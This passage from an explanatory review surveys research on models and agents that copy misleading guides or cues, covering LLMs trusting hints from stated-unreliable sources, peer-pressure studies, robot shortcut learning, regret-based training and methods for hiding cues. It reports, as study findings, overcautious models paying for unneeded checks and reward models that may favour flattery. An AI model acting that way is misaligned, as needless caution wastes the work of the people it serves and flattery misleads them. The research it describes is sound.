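The simplest way to test whether a model copies a guide against the evidence is to tell it how reliable the guide is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on four-option MMLU questions. The prompt included a hint naming one option, from a predictor with a stated accuracy between 0% and 100%.

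Bayes' rule gives the right response. If the predictor is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, it names the right option with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3. The hint should therefore change the log-odds of the option it names by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, where the predictor does no better than chance, and negative below that. If a predictor is always wrong, the option it picks can be ruled out.

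In the experiment, the average change was positive at every stated accuracy, including 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the change by 5.89. The actual increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, so the models adjusted for the stated accuracy, but far too little.

A hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44, enough to take an option from 25% to 34%. A hint from "my dog" raised them by at least 2, which would take the same option to over 70%. ("I must trust the Dog's intuition", Qwen wrote in one of its reasoning traces.)

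The models could move away from an option when directly told to. After a professor's hint that the answer was *not* a particular option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So merely mentioning an option doesn't explain the results, but the models failed to infer from a source always being wrong that the answer was something else.

Even here, the two reasons for copying are hard to fully separate. In some of the traces Guo and colleagues read, the model treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction, while in others it rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent. Telling the model outright that only correct answers count would make it less likely to read the suggestion as an instruction.

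Guo and colleagues also show how training could produce such a habit. They gave a small artificial model hints from two sources, one informative and one not, and rewarded it equally for choosing either source's hinted answer. Afterwards, it followed the uninformative source too. They don't claim this happened to Qwen and Gemma, but reward models that favour flattery could have a similar effect.

### Learning from a guide's record

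MEDAL-ADR was given no description of the bot's reliability and had to infer it from events. Some studies give language models a record from which to infer reliability. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) showed models earlier quiz rounds with their peers. The share of those rounds in which the peers had agreed with the model ranged from none to all. The peers then gave the most plausible wrong answer to a new question. Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers when the peers had never agreed with it, and 54.0% when they always had.

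The peers' record of agreement with the model mattered, but peers who had disagreed with it every time still persuaded it to abandon about a third of its correct answers. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A peer who always disagrees with a usually correct model is probably unreliable, but the model can conclude this only if it is confident in its own past answers.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) measures models' estimates of reliability directly. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 kept running estimates of how often each of six advisers was right. The estimates fell as the researchers gave the advisers more misleading information, so these models' prior probability for bad advice was well above zero. But when an adviser's accuracy was nearly 0, the estimates stayed at around 0.2.

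In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to MEDAL-ADR's training. They used RL to train small language models to answer questions after seeing the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The prompt also contained the peers' answers from five earlier rounds but did not mark which were correct. The reward depended only on whether the model's final answer was right.

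They then changed the peers' behavior at test time. In one test, the peers swapped roles, so the one with the good record was now wrong. In the other, both were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

| Test in Zhou and colleagues | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without peers | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| One peer right, as in training | 73.0% | 75.7% |
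| Peers swap roles | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 12.2% |

If the model had chosen between its peers by their past records, it would have done terribly when the peers swapped roles. Its accuracy fell only moderately, so it mostly ignored the records and picked the more plausible of the two answers. In training, one of the two answers was always right. When neither answer was right, the model got almost every problem wrong, although it had solved 51.4% of the maths problems alone before the RL training.

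"One of these answers is right" was thus a misleading cue learned from a correct reward, as "the bot is right" was for MEDAL-ADR. There is also better evidence here that the agent once had the skill it needed. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 74 questions, so the modest drops in the third row could partly be chance, but the collapse in the last row could not. The collapse was milder when the peers showed their reasoning, with accuracy at 48.7% on maths and 32.4% on code.

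Larger models can use their peers' track records. Zhou and colleagues gave them no extra training but had them assess the peers' history before seeing the current question. The strongest models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. On a set of 90 questions, with three deceptive peers and one honest one, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% alone, 91.1% with the peers' answers but no history, and 97.8% when it assessed the history first.

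### Models that are too careful

The strongest evidence that language models don't generally follow wrong guides comes from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026). Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a fallible partner, check its work, help it or take over. The models received feedback as they went along. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every step.

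GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, but they still responded to the evidence. In 36 pairs of decisions, the researchers changed what the model knew about the partner and kept its earlier actions the same. Three of the six correctly changed or kept their choice in every pair, though the choice itself wasn't always optimal.

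Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often erred in the opposite direction from MEDAL-ADR. In 32 scenarios where checking a partner's work cost more than it was worth, Claude paid for a check in 29 and Gemini in 26. When choosing a contract, both bought extra protection after the partner had succeeded, and even more after it had failed.

These models had an advantage over MEDAL-ADR because the prompt told them that the partner could fail and how, so they didn't need to discover that possibility from the feedback. Choosing between checking and delegating also involves a different kind of pressure from hearing four peers name the same wrong answer, so a model that handles the choice well might still give in to the peers.

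### A closer match to the anti-expert test

None of these experiments reproduces the anti-expert test exactly. Guo and colleagues state the guide's reliability and give no feedback. In the test with two wrong peers, following the record means trusting one of them, so a model that read the record perfectly would still be misled unless it checked the answer itself. Chu and Huang provide feedback but explain the partner's possible faults in advance.

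A closer match would be to give a model a series of multiple-choice questions that it can usually answer alone, along with an adviser who always names a wrong option. The model would be told that only correct answers count, but nothing about the adviser's reliability, and it would learn after each question whether it was right. For comparison, the same questions would be run with no adviser and with one who picks at random.

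If accuracy started low and recovered within a few questions, the model would have done what MEDAL-ADR failed to do. It could even do better than it does alone, because an adviser who is always wrong rules out one of the four options, raising a blind guess's chance of success from 25% to 33%.

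## Changing the training and checking that the cue has gone

Once a test shows that an agent relies on a misleading cue, the simplest repair is to add training examples in which the cue is wrong. This doesn't change the training method, and it worked for CoinRun, where moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough. If designers can't think of such examples, a program can search for them. If nobody can produce them, the remaining options are to hide the cue or have the agent ask for help.

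### Partners who are sometimes wrong

MEDAL-ADR's developers suggested a repair of this kind, which was to train the agent with noisy experts and experts that have other aims. The goal was for it to benefit from selective social learning, which means using evidence of reliability to decide whom to copy and when to explore alone. Nobody seems to have published the result of training MEDAL-ADR this way, so one can only estimate how it would behave.

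By the earlier estimates for flat ground, an agent that follows an anti-expert throughout, instead of working out the order, loses 39 points per episode. If one training episode in 50 had an anti-expert, the average loss would be 0.78 points per episode, or about 3% of the available reward. In CoinRun, exceptions that reduced reward by roughly 0.8% were enough to change what the agent learned.

That comparison may be too optimistic. The CoinRun agent only had to look at the coin, whereas MEDAL-ADR would have to remember its penalties over long walks and risk losing a point on a guess. It might learn only to stop entering spheres after a penalty, which already recovers more than half of the 39 points.

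It would probably be better to start training with good experts and add bad ones gradually. Agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, and meeting many bad experts early in training could have the same effect.

The training system would also need a different measure of progress. It makes the tasks harder when the cultural transmission metric is high, and this metric divides the agent's gain by the bot's own score. An anti-expert's score is negative. An agent that followed one to −21.5, and scored 0 alone, would get

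(−21.5 − 0) / (−21.5) = 1

which is what a perfect learner gets beside a true expert. The system would then make the tasks harder as if all were well. Dividing by the score of a good expert in the same world would avoid this.

The bad partners also need to differ from each other. If every bot in training were either always right or always wrong, the agent could learn that a single penalty proves a bot useless, and it would then abandon a bot that is right 80% of the time. The language models that Zhou and colleagues trained learned a similar rule, that one of their two peers must be right. Such rules would earn less reward if the bots had many levels of reliability and some changed partway through an episode.

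### Robot data from separate laboratories

Large collections of robot demonstrations can contain unintended misleading cues because different laboratories record different tasks in different rooms. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes. Scenes vary little within a sub-dataset and rarely resemble those in another, so the background identifies the sub-dataset and narrows down the task. When the researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

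They analyse a simple case with two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Entropy measures variety in bits, with 0 bits for a single option, 1 for two equally likely options and 2 for four. Let C be the entropy of the tasks plus the entropy of the viewpoints, added up over both sub-datasets. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

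4 / (4 + C)

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four of each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third, but the viewpoint still narrows the eight possible tasks to four. Variety within the sub-datasets makes the cue less useful relative to everything else the robot has to know, but only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it.

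In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on pairs of sub-datasets. Each sub-dataset combined certain viewpoints with certain object positions, and the tests swapped these combinations. When the sub-datasets had little variety and differed greatly from each other, the policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. They sometimes succeeded when the sub-datasets were more varied or more alike, but extra object positions didn't help a policy that received no language instructions.

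More variety can also make things worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, one policy's success in the swapped test dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now appeared with only one task.

They repeated the test on a real robot arm with π0, a large pretrained policy. They fine-tuned it on one object filmed by camera A and another filmed by camera B. When they asked for the second object while using camera A, the robot often carried out the first task. One attempted repair added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The other used an image generator to show each original recording from the other camera's position. The table's middle column gives a human rating of the robot's reliance on the camera viewpoint, starting at 0 for none.

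| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Same, with generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |
| Same, with a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The third object helped even though each original object still appeared from only one side. Each camera now had two possible tasks, so the policy needed the instruction to choose between them. All the figures are multiples of 5%, so each row may come from as few as 20 trials, but even then a rise from 20% to 75% would be unlikely by chance.

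Generated images are easier to produce than new recordings, but in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a large share of synthetic video dilutes what the robot learns from real demonstrations and can make training unstable. Testing several shares takes a lot of computing, since one training run of π0 on their 200 recordings took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors. They therefore estimate a good share before training, using a pretrained vision network's representations of each mixture. They report that this raised success in unfamiliar settings by over 54% in tests on two physical tasks, picking up a toy and folding clothes.

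### Searching for levels where cue and goal separate

People can add exceptions by hand only if they already suspect a particular cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training methods that search for exceptions automatically. They compare these with domain randomisation, the usual practice of drawing training levels at random from a fixed distribution. Exceptions had to be fairly common before domain randomisation stopped their mouse from running to the corner.

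The search relies on regret, which measures how far a policy π falls short in a level θ:

regret(π, θ) = best possible expected reward in θ − expected reward of π in θ

If finding the cheese is worth 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is somewhere else that the mouse could have reached. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, picks levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those levels. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is highest on levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary can pick those levels without anyone first identifying the corner as the cue.

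An adversary that instead minimized the mouse's reward could pick mazes in which a wall cuts off the cheese. The mouse would score 0 there whatever it did, so it would learn nothing. Its regret would also be 0, so an adversary that maximized regret would gain nothing by picking such a maze.

#### The guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the situation in which this should help. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that training might instil, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a fixed amount. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a move from training, where a share α of the levels are distinguishing, to deployment, where a larger share β are. The dangerous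 case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Their theorem states that a policy within ε of the optimum under minimax regret training is also within ε of the best possible reward after any such shift. The reasoning is short if the policy can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Training to within ε of zero leaves a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. Ordinary training limits only the average regret over the training mixture, so it can stop at a policy that fails in every rare exception.

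The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, so training with an adversary that can't produce anti-experts doesn't protect against them. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it. The guarantee is weaker when the policy can't observe everything that matters. For example, in MEDAL-ADR's game, even an ideal agent would lose a few points while finding out whether to trust the bot.

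#### What happened in the three games

In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels with high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a basic version that can only reuse levels it has drawn at random, and a more advanced one, ACCEL, that also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both require a value for the maximum possible reward in a level. One estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the maximum exactly, which is possible for small mazes but seldom for real tasks.

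When 1% of the levels were exceptions, with the cheese away from the corner, every version of regret training taught the mouse to look for it, while domain randomisation did not. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every share of exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. When there were no exceptions, the basic version had none to reuse, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into an exception.

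The methods failed in other cases, most clearly in the game with keys and chests. There, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own record. This is because the search can miss a habit that keeps the agent from ever doing well. Suppose a level has three chests, and an agent that wastes its time collecting keys has never opened more than one. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary passes over a level that the agent needs to practise.

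MEDAL-ADR's game would avoid that problem, because the designers can find a near-best score by running a scripted bot that knows the order. If the adversary could choose the bot's behaviour as well as the terrain, an agent that followed an anti-expert would have a regret of about 45 points (23.5 + 21.5), and the adversary would soon choose mostly anti-experts. If the agent then began to distrust every bot, its regret alongside good experts would rise, and the adversary would start choosing good experts again. This is a prediction, and again nobody seems to have published an attempt.

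### Hiding the cue

Hiding a cue doesn't require the data to contain exceptions to it, but it is easy to hide too little or too much. Lee's drone showed both problems. When only its last command was hidden, it copied its velocity instead, and when both were hidden, it flew badly. Recent methods differ mainly in who decides what to hide.

#### Controlling how demonstrations start

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical test to choose which parts of the observation to hide. In the brake-light example, the method would place the car and the pedestrian at random before each demonstration. At the first moment nobody has braked, so the image of the pedestrian is related to the pedestrian's position but the brake light is not. The method keeps a part of the observation only if some variable of the starting state is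 related both to that part and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards, and it hides the rest. The test has to use the first moment because the expert's own actions later make almost everything correlated.

The researchers prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under several assumptions about the expert, the method never hides anything the expert uses. They tried it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm, and in both they marked the image with the expert's previous action. Without a reward function or further questions to the expert, the method produced clones that did much better than ordinary ones. On the pole task, they did nearly as well as clones trained after the researchers had covered the mark by hand.

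A gap remained with the arm. The method first has to split each image into separate variables, and Pfrommer and colleagues suspect that the split was imperfect. If one variable mixes the mark with the arm's position, the method can't hide the mark without also hiding the position.

The method also guarantees only that it won't hide what the expert uses, so it may still keep a misleading cue. For example, a drone's velocity is part of its starting state and probably has some relation to the expert's next command. If it does, the test would keep the velocity, and the clone could go on copying it.

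#### Asking the teacher what matters

The teacher giving a demonstration usually knows what matters. With *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects and names others aloud. Software then blacks out the rest of each training image, and the robot learns to act on what remains. A second network learns to extract the same information from the full image, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech later.

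In one experiment, a robot had to stir a pan of vegetables but scoop a pan of meat. During training, the researchers placed a tomato can nearby whenever the pan held vegetables and a sauce bottle whenever it held meat. In the tests, the nearby object no longer indicated which food was in the pan. In this task and three others, CIVIL succeeded more often than two alternatives, one that focused on segmented objects and one that used language instructions.

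The extra information takes time to give, so Dai and colleagues also compared the methods using equal teaching time. Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained one robot on seven minutes of each kind. The robot succeeded in over 77% of the tests when trained with the extra information, compared with about 40% when trained without it.

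Some of this gain may be unrelated to misleading cues, because the markers also give exact positions, which would help a robot find a cup in any scene. The method also depends on the teacher giving a complete account. If a cook watches a warning light but neither marks nor mentions it, the software hides the light.

#### Guiding attention instead of blacking out

A gentler method leaves the image unchanged. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on human-labelled video to mark the relevant parts of an image. While fine-tuning a robot policy, they penalised differences between those marks and the policy's attention (the weights it uses to combine parts of the image). When the penalty conflicted with learning the right action, the training dropped the conflicting part of the update.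 This happened in more than half of the 20,000 steps. The finished policy runs on ordinary images without the marking network.

The researchers tested the policies in familiar scenes and in scenes with added distractions. These are the average success rates for π0.5, the successor to π0, calculated from the results for each task.

| Tasks | Familiar scenes, without / with guidance | Distractions, without / with guidance |
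|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks | 83% / 88% | 41% / 71% |
| Five physical tasks | 60% / 69% | 27% / 53% |

Success in familiar scenes rose slightly, so the guidance doesn't seem to have removed anything the tasks required. But most of the distractions were extra objects, such as socks on a table, which had not predicted the right action in training. Coping with such clutter is useful but different from giving up a cue. In the test that came closest to breaking a link from training, a cabinet door that had been closed in every demonstration was open, and guidance raised success from 23% to 53%.

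Sun and colleagues name the labelling as the main limitation. It takes human time, and it can fail when an object is hidden or when it's unclear what is relevant.

#### Blindfolding the expert

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid information from the expert but not from the clone. In two maze games, the human demonstrators could see only the area around their character. In a robot task, they had to fit a peg into a hole without seeing the hole's shape. They couldn't go straight to the goal, so they had to search for it, which also works when the goal is somewhere new. Clones of these demonstrators did better on mazes and pegs that weren't in the training data than clones of demonstrators who could see everything.

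The paper also derives an upper limit on how far a clone falls short on new tasks. One term in it grows with

√(I / m)

where I is the amount of information about the particular task that reaches the expert's decisions and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, just as demonstrating four times as many tasks would. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the expert choose worse actions, so the method suits tasks that people can still complete by searching.

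When the suspected cue is the previous action, a further risk is that the clone may learn to repeat its last move. It needs a record of its past moves because where a searcher goes next depends on where they have already looked, but that record also contains the cue. Zisselman and colleagues aim to improve performance on new tasks in general, so a practitioner who uses their method against a particular cue would still have to test for it.

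Markers and attention guidance are the better-tested choices for a robot that has to work among real objects, since both have worked on physical robot arms. The method of Pfrommer and colleagues is the only one with a guarantee against hiding too much, but its evidence comes from two simple simulations.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Sometimes following the cue and pursuing the goal lead to the same behavior in every situation available before deployment. Designers can then keep several hypotheses about the goal and let the agent ask which is right. Often they train several policies on the same data from different random starts (an ensemble) and have the agent call a mentor when the policies disagree.

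The toy classifier of wolves and huskies shows when this works. Suppose ten copies start with small random weights. If the snow is no stronger a signal than the animal, each copy's answer for a husky on snow depends only on its random start. All ten would agree about once in 500 times (2 × ½¹⁰), so there would nearly always be a disagreement to report. If the snow is three times as strong, a copy that starts with weights a and b ends with a score for the husky on snow of

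0.8 − 1.8a + 0.6b

For starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1, this lies between 0.56 and 1.04, so all ten copies answer "wolf". An ensemble can therefore expose a cue that the copies picked up by chance, but not one that the training method favours. Ten copies of MEDAL-ADR would probably all follow the anti-expert.

One remedy is to make the members differ on purpose. In their search for the right causal graph, de Haan and colleagues made each candidate policy ignore different variables. They asked the expert only where those policies disagreed, and needed far fewer answers than DAgger did. They asked during training, however, and a deployed agent needs its own signal for when to ask. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and others (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

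Unfamiliarity would be a poor signal for when MEDAL-ADR should ask for help, because an anti-expert looks just like an expert until the first penalty. The agent could instead ask a mentor after a penalty. If the mentor names a correct next sphere each time, the agent needs at most three answers to learn the order of five spheres. It would gain a point at the first sphere, lose one at the second, and be right from then on, for a score of about 21.5. That is 43 points more than it would score by following the anti-expert to the end, but only 4 more than an agent that can work out the order from its own penalties would score, so the value of a mentor depends on what the agent can do alone.

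Asking after a penalty also produces false alarms. Suppose again that an agent beside a good expert loses a point by accident on 1% of its moves, and that one bot in 1,000 is an anti-expert. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that asked after every penalty would make more than 200 needless calls for each useful one. Waiting for two penalties in a row would reduce the needless calls to about two, but the agent would score two points less when the bot really is wrong, because it would lose a point on a second wrong sphere instead of gaining one.

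### Testing the repaired agent

A repaired agent has to pass the test that exposed the fault, with the cue reversed again. For MEDAL-ADR, this means new episodes with an anti-expert. The tester also has to confirm that the agent still learns from a good expert, because an agent that has learned to ignore every bot would pass the first test too. The table gives estimated scores on flat ground, including some for a bot that is right 80% of the time.

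| Agent | Expert | Bot right 80% of the time | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every bot | 23.5 | 14.5 | −21.5 |
| Ignores every bot and stops at one sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies selectively | 23.5 | 14.5 or more | Up to 17.5 |

The middle column detects an agent that gives up on a bot after a single mistake. Such an agent could do well beside both the expert and the anti-expert, yet miss most of the benefit of following a fairly good guide. The tester should also hide the expert halfway through some episodes, as in the original tests, to check that the agent still remembers the route.

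Other repairs need the same two-sided check. After retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, some reward models penalized lists too heavily, and the language model that stopped making needless searches may have stopped searching altogether. After hiding an input, a tester should look for tasks that require it. The swapped-viewpoint test of Xing and colleagues is a good model for checking the effect of added robot data, because it uses only objects and viewpoints from the robot's training, in new combinations.

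The agent may also have moved on to another cue. To find out, the tester can list everything that stayed the same in the new training and vary those things one at a time. If all the anti-experts in training followed the star-shaped route, the test should include one that shuttles between two spheres and one that goes wrong halfway. If they all walked a little more slowly than the experts, the agent may have learned to distrust slow bots, and the tester can check this with a fast anti-expert. The tester should also set aside a few kinds of wrong partner before training and use them only for this test. For a cloned policy, the tester can repeat the swap test on every input, including those nobody suspected before the repair.

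A short run of successes is weak evidence that the cue no longer affects the agent. If an agent never follows the cue in n independent trials, its true rate of following it could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 trials and 1% for 300. These limits apply only to the agent tested, so judging the new training method requires training and testing several agents from different random starts.
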